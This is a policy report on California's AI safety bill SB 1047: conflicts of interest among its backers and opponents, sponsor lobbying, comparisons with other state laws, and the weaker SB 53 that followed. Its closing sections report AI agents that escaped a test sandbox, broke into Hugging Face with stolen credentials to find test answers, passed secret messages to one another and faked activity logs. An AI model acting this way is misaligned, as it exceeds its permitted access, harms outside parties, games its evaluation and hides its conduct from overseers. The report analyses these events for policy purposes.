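Gray Swan would have been badly placed to audit developers, whatever it promised. The bill's final text called for an "independent audit", and a company that had sold a developer its testing tools could not independently judge whether the developer had tested its model properly. Since 2002, American law has barred accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, for much the same reason. Gray Swan, whose business was already selling tools, would have had to choose between that and selling audits.

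Selling tools to auditors was more plausible. Hendrycks's comparison with PwC was mostly fair, since the California Legislature asked auditors to assess a developer's "internal controls", a term from accounting. But auditing and testing were harder to separate than he suggested. The audit covered all of a developer's safety duties, and one of them was to have a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find unreasonable risks. An auditor would have struggled to check that without judging whether the tests were good enough. Some auditors might have wanted to repeat the tests, and the bill required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to do so.

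The best argument that Gray Swan stood to gain is that the bill required developers to test their models before release, and Shade was an obvious product to buy for that purpose. Pirate Wires made this point in passing when it said Gray Swan could sell services for developers to include in their safety protocols. The testing requirement was separate from the audit requirement and had been in the bill since February, before anyone had proposed compulsory audits.

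In a later article, Goldman blurred the difference by writing that critics saw a conflict because the bill would require companies to use "auditing tools". The bill required companies to hire auditors and test their models, but it did not require them to buy any particular tool.

The bill would have brought Gray Swan few customers because it covered so few developers. Companies that can spend $100 million on training a model usually have their own testing teams. Several had already promised the White House that outside experts would test their models, so only the extra testing they did because of the bill would have been new business for Gray Swan.

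Still, a small company does not need many customers. To use invented figures, if five developers had each spent an extra $1 million a year on outside testing tools and Gray Swan had won a fifth of that, it would have earned $1 million a year, about six times the value of its British contract. A law could therefore matter a lot to a start-up while hardly affecting the developers who paid for the tools.

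Gray Swan stood to gain less from its model, Cygnet. A company such as Google would not have replaced its own model with Cygnet because of SB 1047, and the bill put no safety duties on ordinary businesses choosing which model to use.

Pirate Wires made the strongest claim, suggesting that Hendrycks could gain "enormous power" over the industry by setting its standards. Under the bill, a court could compare one developer's protocol with another's, so if most developers had used Shade, one that did not might have had to explain why. But the bill did not name any company's tools as a standard, and it required developers only to consider industry best practices. A developer could also have used a competitor's product or built its own.

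Hendrycks had a conflict of interest because he helped shape and promote the bill while he owned part of a company that could have gained from it. That would be true even if he never thought about the money. He should have given up the stake, or at least told legislators about it, before he testified. But there is no evidence that he asked for the audit clause, and his unpaid and nearly unpaid jobs make greed an unlikely motive. The possible gain was also much smaller than the $20 million figure suggests.

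### What did the opponents stand to gain?

Many people who fought SB 1047 had a financial interest in the outcome. The table covers the same questions for them as for Hendrycks.

| | Financial interest | Influence | Likely effect on that interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Stake in Gray Swan | Ran the charity linked to a sponsor; testified | Possible extra sales of testing tools |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI | Would probably have had to comply | Campaigned against the bill | The veto spared them costs and legal risk |
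| Anthropic | Would probably have had to comply | Obtained many of the August amendments | The amendments reduced its legal risk |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in AI companies | Campaigned publicly and hired a lobbyist close to Newsom | Unclear, since few start-ups would have been covered |
| Fei-Fei Li | Founder of an AI start-up | Opponents in Congress cited her article | Unclear |
| Nancy Pelosi | Investments weighted towards AI, according to Alexander | Opposed the bill publicly | Probably small |

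Anthropic is the best-documented case, because its July letter listed the changes it wanted. Nobody has produced a comparable letter from Hendrycks asking for a clause that would help Gray Swan. But everyone who read Anthropic's letter knew that a company was asking for rules it could accept, so they could discount its arguments.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", is therefore the closest comparison with Hendrycks. She wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown rule would harm open-source AI. Members of Congress who opposed the bill cited her article, and Pelosi called her California's top AI academic. According to an article quoted in Astral Codex Ten, neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned her billion-dollar AI start-up, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Newsom named her first when he announced a group of AI advisers on the day of the veto.

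Li, like Hendrycks, had an undisclosed interest and spoke with the authority of a scientist. It is just as uncertain whether the bill would have affected her company's value. The company would have had to comply only if it trained a model costing more than $100 million. It might have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped publishing models, or if the bill had made investors nervous. Her most powerful backer opposed the bill, but that does not show that the backer influenced what she wrote. She may simply have believed her argument, as Hendrycks presumably believed in the bill.

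Hendrycks faced public criticism and gave up his stake, but there is no sign that Li came under similar pressure to choose between her company and her role as Newsom's adviser.

Alexander also wondered whether Pelosi's investments had influenced her, but he presented the idea as conspiratorial and offered no evidence for it. He was similarly unsure about Ron Conway, the investor close to Newsom. Conway had some AI investments, Alexander wrote, but no more than many people who did not lobby against the bill.

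Share prices give a rough idea of how much investors in large companies had at stake. After the veto, shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the NASDAQ index, according to Astral Codex Ten. The day before, prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so share prices should already have included about a third of any damage investors expected. If investors had thought the law would cut these companies' value by 3 percent, the veto should have lifted the shares by about 1 percent more than the market.

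No such rise appeared. The test is crude, because shares often move by 1 percent in a day for unrelated reasons, and it could easily have missed a smaller effect. It also excludes companies without public shares, which in 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the start-ups in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio. But the result suggests that Pelosi, or anyone else who owned shares in the largest technology companies, had little money at stake in SB 1047.

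### What California makes sponsors disclose

California's Political Reform Act requires organisations that employ lobbyists to register with the state and file quarterly reports. Each report must list the organisation's spending, the bills it lobbied on, its political contributions, and any gifts or meals for officials. An organisation without a lobbyist must also report if it spends at least $5,000 in a quarter on influencing legislation.

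Under these rules, a sponsor has the same reporting duties as any other group that lobbies. It does not have to report that it is sponsoring a bill or who gave it the money. Committee analyses normally name a bill's sponsors but do not list their financial interests. The analyses of SB 1047 named the Action Fund as a sponsor, but the rules did not require anyone to tell legislators about Gray Swan.

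Officials have to disclose much more. Legislators and many of their staff file yearly statements of their investments, including any stake worth $2,000 or more in a company that does business in the state. If Wiener had owned part of Gray Swan, the public could have found out. The law covers conflicts of interest among the people who decide on a bill, but an outsider who supplies its technical details may have more influence over its contents than most of the legislators who vote on it.

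Charities and social welfare organisations publish yearly federal tax returns that list their leaders' pay and certain dealings with insiders, but the returns do not have to list a director's shares in a company that does no business with the organisation. They also appear too late to help anyone judge a bill, often after the legislature has finished with it.

Since 2021, the US House of Representatives has required people who testify for private organisations to say whether they are directors, officers or advisers of any body with an interest in the subject of the hearing. A similar rule in the California legislature would probably have revealed Gray Swan on 2 July, two weeks before its launch. It would not have applied to Li, because she made her case in a magazine.

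SB 1047 itself contained a stricter rule, but only for members of the state's new Board of Frontier Models, who could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. The rule might not have covered a stake in Gray Swan, which was neither an auditor nor the developer of a covered model. Someone with a stake in a company selling tests to every regulated developer could arguably still have taken the board's seat for an expert in AI safety.

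## How does SB 1047 compare with other California laws drafted by advocates?

Lobbying groups commonly help write bills in Sacramento, though Pirate Wires and Ball treated it as damning that one had helped write SB 1047. De Sá (2010) counted the bills of the 2007–08 session in *How lobbyists have taken over the legislative process*, for the San Jose Mercury News, and found that about 39 percent had an outside sponsor and that these made up 60 percent of the session's new laws. Almost half of the 1,883 sponsored bills became law, compared with about one in five of the 2,982 others. Only one of the 122 legislators in that session refused to introduce a sponsored bill.

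The political scientist Mary Kroeger (2022) found much the same over a longer period in *Groups as Lawmakers*. The committee analyses she used, from 1993 to 2014, listed a sponsor for 40 percent of bills and more than 60 percent of new laws.

Later counts are much lower. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* found sponsors listed for only 15 percent of bills in 2013–14. But legislators report sponsors voluntarily, and one legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the Capitol had learned from the Mercury News stories to stop identifying so many bills as sponsored. The drop therefore probably reflects a change in disclosure more than a change in who was writing bills.

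| Session | Count by | Share of bills with a sponsor | Share of new laws with a sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2014 | Kroeger | 40% | Over 60% |
| 2007–08 | Mercury News | 39% | 60% |
| 2009–10 | Mercury News, as reported by Consumer Watchdog | 37% | More than half |
| 2013–14 | KQED | 15% | About 23%, calculated from its success rates |

According to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*, 67 percent of the sponsored bills it identified in 2013–14 became law, compared with 43 percent of all bills. In 2007–08, just under half of sponsored bills became law. The article reports a rise from 60 percent, but it misread that figure, which was the share of new laws that were sponsored. The 67 percent covers only bills for which legislators were willing to name the sponsor.

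Sponsors pick bills they think they can win, so these figures overstate how much sponsorship helps. Kroeger tried to correct for this by comparing sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones, and the sponsored bills were still more likely to pass. She also found that legislators use fewer outside bills as they gain experience. Wiener had been in the Senate for seven years when he introduced SB 1047, and he brought his own outline for the bill.

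An outside sponsor doesn't necessarily control a bill. California Globe points out that even a bill drafted entirely by its sponsor usually has to pass at least four committees and both houses, and rarely comes out unchanged. Senator Jerry Hill told KQED that he counted a bill as sponsored only if an interest group controlled it throughout, including which amendments to accept, and by that definition SB 1047 had no sponsor.

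### What a sponsor gives a legislator

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists give free help to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff for all of them, while a lobbyist specialises in one and can supply research, political intelligence and labour. Political scientists used to explain lobbying mainly as persuasion or as a trade of money for votes, but neither explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with their allies.

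How much a lobbyist's help advances their cause depends on the kind of help. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours of staff time a month and would spend 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist takes over 20 hours of work that the office had already planned, such as writing a speech. The office now has the equivalent of 120 hours. If it divides them in the same proportions as before, it spends 24 hours on AI, so the lobbyist's 20 hours of help add only four hours of work on AI.

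Hall and Deardorff thought that lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because the legislator has to put in effort too. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends on AI, the office's 20 hours produce 40 hours of work. Progress on AI also takes less of the office's time than before, relative to other issues, so the office may decide to spend more time on it.

The theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially those who are good at getting bills passed, and will mostly leave opponents and undecided legislators alone. It also predicts that legislators will welcome public interest groups with no money or votes to offer, as long as the groups know something useful.

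This describes the drafting of SB 1047 quite well. Wiener already wanted a law and had a record of passing difficult housing bills. CAIS had little influence over elections but knew how AI models worked. Wiener published his outline before asking for help, which fits a later refinement of the theory. In *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), a formal model of lobbying, policymakers sometimes act to attract help as well as accepting it.

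The theory may also explain why the same sponsors did badly with Newsom. Free research helps politicians who share the sponsors' aim get more done, but it does little for a governor who doubts that aim and can veto the bill.

Research on model bills leads to a different prediction. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together companies and mostly Republican state legislators to write bills that the legislators can introduce in their own states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez combined leaked ALEC documents with a survey of state legislators, both from 1995. He found that ALEC's bills were more likely to become law where legislators spent less of their time on legislation and had fewer resources. Conservative states passed more of them, and junior legislators were more likely to introduce them.

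He had in mind legislatures like those in 16 states described in his summary for LSE (2014), where legislators reported spending only about half their time on the job, for barely $20,000 a year and with very little staff. California's legislators work full time and have professional committee staff, so on this theory they should depend less on a sponsor's draft and change more of it.

The legislature changed a great deal of SB 1047, including its exemption for safer models and the loophole for copies. But Hertel-Fernandez measured capacity for each state as a whole, and a well-staffed legislature can still know very little about a new subject. In 2023 hardly anyone in the Capitol could have said how much computing a dangerous model would need. The legislature seems to have relied on outsiders for the first draft, but much less by June, once committee staff had had time to study the bill.

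Hertel-Fernandez's other condition, that legislators already sympathise with the group, also holds in California, though there the legislators are Democrats rather than Republicans. *Interest groups often write legislation*, a newspaper article reprinted by Lake Tahoe News, found that legislators most often named unions and liberal public interest groups as sponsors.

### An industry bill for comparison

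Companies also write technology bills for California, and their bills can fail too. In the 2007–08 session MySpace, then a leading social network, sponsored a bill to help it keep people with certain criminal records off its site. MySpace presented the bill as a way to protect children from sexual predators, but the bill also gave the company broad immunity from lawsuits by anyone it had shut out.

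A committee analyst spotted the clause and wrote that the bill raised "troubling issues of manipulation of the legislative process", as de Sá reported. The Assembly passed the bill anyway, but it died in the Senate. A bill sponsored by the security company Symantec failed in the same session because of a concern about lawsuits, according to the Mercury News' *Term limits shift balance of power to special interests*.

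These two are not typical. In the Assembly, 51 percent of bills sponsored by private interests became law that session, compared with 18 percent of bills with no sponsor. Plumbing manufacturers won a law giving their industry control over tests for lead in taps, despite protests from more than 50 health and consumer groups. Still, the MySpace bill is a useful comparison for SB 1047. Both sponsors had popular aims, staff exposed flaws in both bills, and neither sponsor, unlike Alastair Mactaggart, had any way to get a law if the legislature or governor refused.

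### A privacy law in a week

Mactaggart, a San Francisco Bay Area property developer, became interested in privacy at a cocktail party in 2017, much as Wiener became interested in AI safety at dinners. A Google engineer told Mactaggart how advertisers tracked people's location, spending and political views. Mactaggart wrote a ballot initiative instead of looking for a legislator to carry a bill. A ballot initiative is a proposed law that goes straight to the voters if enough of them sign a petition.

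He put $3 million into the campaign, which spent $1.63 million on collecting signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. The cost was $4.46 per required signature, which implies that roughly 365,000 were required.

California lets an initiative's proponents withdraw it until the state certifies it for the ballot, 131 days before the election. In 2018 that deadline was 28 June. Legislators offered Mactaggart a bill, and he agreed to withdraw his initiative if the governor signed the bill by then. *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative Takes Major Step* (2018), a briefing by the law firm Manatt, noted that less than a week remained and that the text had to be public for 72 hours before a vote. Any serious change after 25 June would have risked missing the deadline.

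The initiative became eligible for the ballot on 25 June, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018). The next day the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill, AB 375. Both houses passed it on 28 June, a few hours before the deadline, according to *California passes landmark privacy legislation* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Jerry Brown signed it and Mactaggart withdrew his measure. LegiScan's *CA AB375* lists the votes as 73–0 in the Assembly and 36–0 in the Senate, though Capitol Weekly reported 69–0 in the Assembly.

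Each side set a condition to protect itself. According to the digest reproduced by Plural Policy, the bill would take effect only if Mactaggart withdrew the initiative. He would not withdraw it until Brown had signed the bill. Companies had been organising a campaign against the initiative. A statute had one great advantage for them, since the legislature could easily amend it later.

Mactaggart gave up some enforcement provisions to get the deal. His initiative would have let consumers and whistleblowers help enforce its rules. The bill that became the California Consumer Privacy Act let individuals sue over data breaches and left most other enforcement to the Attorney General. Consumer Watchdog thought the bill might be weaker than the initiative, but said the initiative had "provided the leverage" for a compromise.

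### Why he went back to the ballot

Companies spent 2019 trying to change the new law. One bill would have exempted targeted advertising, which was much of what had first worried Mactaggart. The Attorney General's office said it lacked the staff and expertise to police the whole internet. Senator Bob Hertzberg, who had helped negotiate the 2018 deal, now urged Mactaggart to bypass the legislature, according to the Benton Institute's *The Fight Over the Fight Over California's Privacy Future*, and Mactaggart did not intend to bargain again.

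The result was the 52-page Proposition 24. It created a state agency to enforce the privacy law, with a five-member board appointed by the governor, the Attorney General and the leaders of the two legislative houses. The legislature could amend the measure only in ways that furthered its purpose of protecting privacy, according to IAPP's *CPRA promises short term consumer benefits, long term uncertainty*. Mactaggart put in $5 million, nearly all the money spent in the race, while opponents raised $45,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters approve Prop. 24, ushering in new rules for online privacy* (2020). The measure was ahead with 56 percent the day after the vote.

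Few technology companies campaigned against Mactaggart's ballot measure. The strongest opposition came from potential allies, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which disliked a clause letting companies charge more to people who refused to share their data and wanted individuals to be able to sue. Mactaggart might have had to satisfy these groups to pass a bill in the legislature, but he could ignore them in a ballot campaign. In *Californians*, a blog post urging a no vote, the law professor Eric Goldman objected that one rich man was replacing a law that had barely taken effect and had made himself the state's "unelected privacy autocrat".

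SB 1047 would have created a similar agency, the Frontier Model Division, but Wiener dropped it from the bill in August 2024, partly to meet Anthropic's terms. Mactaggart kept his agency because by 2020 he no longer needed the consent of the companies or the legislature.

### The Design Code and the courts

The Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022 became law without a ballot measure behind it. Its sponsor was the 5Rights Foundation, a British children's charity founded by Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords. Kidron had already won an amendment to Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 that made the country's privacy regulator write a code for online services used by children. 5Rights brought the idea to California, where Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, and Jordan Cunningham, a Republican, introduced it as AB 2273. (Two years later, Wicks received Anthropic's letter on SB 1047.)

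The bill required online services likely to be used by children to default to protective privacy settings, estimate users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children, and assess the risks of new features before launching them. No legislator voted against it, and Newsom signed it in September 2022.

The 5Rights bill is the closest of these cases to a model bill, because 5Rights brought a text that another government had already tested. Large companies were already following the British code when California considered its version, so it was hard for them to argue that nobody knew how to comply. The sponsors of SB 1047 had no comparable law to cite.

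The industry fought the Design Code harder in court. NetChoice, the trade association that later asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, sued in December 2022, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech. A federal judge blocked it in September 2023, before it took effect. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on the law's risk assessments, because they would have made companies judge whether lawful content might harm children. It told the judge to reconsider the rest of the law. She blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and California appealed.

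So 5Rights did not get a working law, even though its bill passed unanimously and the governor signed it. SB 1047 might have faced a similar suit, since it also required companies to write and publish documents about risk. It would probably have been easier to defend, because its assessments concerned weapons and cyberattacks and did not require companies to judge what people could read.

| Measure | Who drafted it | Leverage | Industry's response | Result |
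|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace bill, 2007–08 | Company sponsored it | Popular aim | Sponsor was itself the industry | Died in the Senate |
| Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | Mactaggart wrote the initiative; legislators negotiated the bill | Initiative eligible for the ballot | Prepared to fight the initiative, then accepted the bill | Law within days |
| Proposition 24, 2020 | Mactaggart's campaign | Direct vote | Little public opposition | Law |
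| Design Code, 2022 | 5Rights with Wicks and Cunningham, from a British code | Existing foreign law; child safety | Sued | Signed, then blocked in court in 2023 and 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Wiener's outline; sponsors probably supplied much of the detail | Expertise and public support | Won amendments, then sought a veto | Vetoed |
| Chatbot initiative, 2025–26 | Common Sense Media, later with OpenAI | Threat of a direct vote | OpenAI filed a rival, then joined | Joint measure in January 2026 |

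### Would a ballot threat have saved SB 1047?

The privacy case suggests that Newsom could stop SB 1047 with a veto because its sponsors had no ballot measure to fall back on. If Brown had vetoed AB 375, voters would have decided on a stricter version that November, so the companies that might have asked for a veto had good reason not to. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the companies opposing it got what they wanted and its sponsors had to start again.

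Money was probably not the main obstacle to a ballot initiative. An initiative for the 2024 ballot needed 546,651 valid signatures, which would have cost about $2.4 million at the price per signature Mactaggart paid. Prices had risen a lot since then, but CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. As a charity, it could have spent only part of that on a ballot campaign, and there is no evidence that any donor offered to pay for one.

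Timing was a bigger problem. The deadline for the November 2024 ballot was 27 June, when SB 1047 was still in Assembly committees. To meet it, the sponsors would have had to start collecting signatures early in the year, around when Wiener introduced the bill. By September, when Newsom was deciding, a new initiative could not reach the ballot until November 2026, more than two years later, so he could have vetoed the bill and waited to see whether anger over the veto lasted.

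It is also doubtful that voters would have passed SB 1047. In the poll that Ball helped to write, 62 percent supported the bill, a larger share than voted for Proposition 24. But support appeared weaker after people heard more of the arguments, and companies such as Google and Meta could have paid for a large campaign against it. In 2020, the pandemic and the slump in online advertising distracted Mactaggart's opponents.

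A ballot measure would also have locked in the sponsors' early drafting, because legislators could not have corrected it before the vote. A measure based on the February text would have kept the loophole for copies, which Assembly staff caught only in June. If voters had approved computing thresholds in 2024, changing them might have taken another vote, unless the measure let an agency do it. Because AI changes so quickly, this is a serious objection to using the ballot, and a stronger one than it was for privacy.

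The Design Code also counts against the explanation, because Newsom signed 5Rights' bill even though the group had no ballot initiative to fall back on. In 2025 he also signed SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor to SB 1047, so advocates can evidently get a technology law from him without threatening an initiative.

Newsom's general sympathy for technology companies cannot explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed the Design Code over the objections of much the same industry. In September 2024, he was warning about a "chilling effect" on AI companies, and people close to him were lobbying for a veto. The two industries' political standing may matter more. AI was the state's main economic hope in 2024, while social media companies had few supporters left by 2022.

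The novelty of the harm is a better rival explanation, but it does not by itself explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53, which dealt with the same sort of catastrophe, a year later. The biggest change was how much the law demanded of developers. Still, the harm was less familiar than those behind the earlier laws. In 2018 legislators had just seen the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political firm obtained millions of Facebook users' data. Many parents could describe what social media had done to their own children. Nobody could point to a catastrophe that an AI model had caused, and Newsom asked in his veto message for rules based on evidence. The legislature had nevertheless passed SB 1047 by wide margins.

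The most likely account combines these explanations. SB 1047 would have imposed heavy requirements on powerful companies to prevent something that had not happened, so its opponents could argue for waiting. A credible ballot initiative would have made waiting riskier for them and for Newsom. He might well then have signed a bill in 2024, but probably one closer to SB 53.

### The chatbot initiative

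In 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on films, games and technology, sponsored AB 1064, a bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, for example by encouraging self-harm. The industry lobbied against the bill, and Newsom, who had also vetoed SB 1047, vetoed it that October. He said it was so broad that it might stop minors from using such products altogether. Common Sense Media responded with an initiative for the November 2026 ballot.

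OpenAI filed a competing measure in December. When two conflicting initiatives both pass in California, the one with more votes prevails, so a company can respond to an initiative it opposes with a milder one and a larger advertising budget. In January 2026, before either measure had qualified for the ballot, the two sides agreed to merge their proposals and campaign together.

Although the harm was familiar, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 refused to sign this bill too. OpenAI entered negotiations only under the threat of a ballot vote, less than three months after that veto. This is good evidence that the ballot gives AI advocates leverage they lack in the legislature. But Common Sense Media ended up sharing the drafting with a company it wanted to regulate, a drawback of the ballot route that Mactaggart avoided in 2018, when no company had a rival measure.

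## What did the sponsors do next, and how much of the bill became law?

Scott Wiener started again with the least controversial parts of SB 1047. In January 2025 he introduced SB 53, which at first dealt with CalCompute and whistleblowers. In July he added disclosure rules for the largest AI companies. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the rules as following the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

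### The new list of sponsors

Two of the original sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, returned as sponsors. The Secure AI Project, another policy group, joined them. The CAIS Action Fund was not listed as a sponsor.

It is unclear why. The row over Gray Swan may have made CAIS a less attractive partner, or the Fund may have had other priorities, but these are guesses. By then Dan Hendrycks was working on a different problem, how rival states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. In March 2025 he published a strategy for this with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. CAIS was lukewarm about the new bill. Its AI Safety Newsletter called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

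People who had worked with CAIS were more involved than the list shows. Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the Action Fund throughout 2024, was now Encode's general counsel. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had written CAIS's 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks with Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika.

The sponsors had also changed their argument. In a July 2025 press release, Encode AI (2025) said SB 53 would write into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do. Woodside and Teri Olle both pointed out that the bill followed the advice of the governor's own experts. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence, so this was a shrewd argument to make to him. Olle was still promoting CalCompute, now as a "public option" for cloud computing.

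Encode had spent much of that spring fighting a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering, which would have blocked bills such as SB 53. By its own account, Encode led five open letters against the ban, representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate dropped the ban.

SB 53 still had opponents, including the Chamber of Progress, but fewer legislators objected. The Assembly passed it 45–7, according to the Senate's floor analysis, compared with 48–16 for SB 1047.

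### OpenAI's subpoena

In August 2025, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin first disclosed the subpoena publicly in October, after Newsom had signed the bill, writing on X that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

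Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in that lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin said Encode had no funding from Musk and no contact with him.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about funding, because the organisation had taken sides in court. It is much harder to see how Calvin's messages to legislators about a pending bill related to Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the company's conduct did not look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

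### What survived

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the law Newsom signed, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Changed |
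| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage by listed routes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Mostly narrower |
| Safety plan | Must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Company describes its approach, publishes it and must follow it | Weakened |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | Dropped |
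| Full shutdown | Required | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Company says how it uses outside assessors | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the risk of critical harm has increased | Within 15 days, mostly after harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks | Weakened |
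| Liability | State can sue for damages if a developer fails to take reasonable care | No new standard of care | Dropped |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation; no harm needed | Smaller but easier to impose |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | None | Dropped |
| Changing the thresholds | State agency, within limits | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Weakened |
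| CalCompute | Unfunded plan | Unfunded plan | Kept |

SB 53 kept most of the subjects of SB 1047 but replaced requirements to take precautions with requirements to describe them. For example, a developer has to explain how it protects its model weights, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to protect them. SB 53 does require large companies to follow their own published plans, so a company that promises strong security and neglects it breaks the law, but a company that promises little has fewer commitments to meet.

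This is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, but SB 53 leaves out the company's proposal on liability for catastrophes. The law's opening findings say only that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Anyone harmed by a model would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

The law is stricter than SB 1047 in a few ways. It has no cost test, and it counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold. Large companies also have to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks they find when they use their own models internally.

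### The late cuts

Several of the weaker provisions date from September 2025, days before the final votes. The committee's analysis attributes that month's amendments to "opposition concerns", and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly audits from 2030 and a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models. Both were far milder than their equivalents in SB 1047, and neither was in the signed version.

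The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million between two versions of SB 53, though people sometimes describe this as a cut from SB 1047. SB 1047 had no fixed maximum. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, it would have allowed a first fine of $100 million. Even for the smallest company subject to all of SB 53's duties, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

SB 53's fines are easier to impose, though. The Attorney General can seek one as soon as a large company breaks its plan or makes a false statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

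The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised how few people remained eligible. Suppose an engineer who works on a chatbot's speed notices that a new model keeps escaping its test environment. SB 1047 would have covered the engineer, but SB 53 does not protect the report because managing such risks is not part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law, but a dangerous experiment can be legal.

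### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. That version kept SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which California later gave up. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

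### The audit laws of 2026

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a plan to let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, unlike the duties SB 1047 would have imposed. The first version would have rewarded certified developers with a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Legislators amended the bill before Newsom signed it in September 2026.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. This would have addressed a gap in SB 1047, which required audits before there was an established profession to carry them out. But the register would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

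### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its reporting rule faced a serious test that summer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software.

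KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what followed. The models found an unknown flaw in the software service and used it to escape their sandbox. They moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, so they broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to OpenAI's own test.

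Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### Why the state said no report was due

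At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and a catastrophe as the law defines it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has suggested that the damage came near the law's $1 billion threshold.

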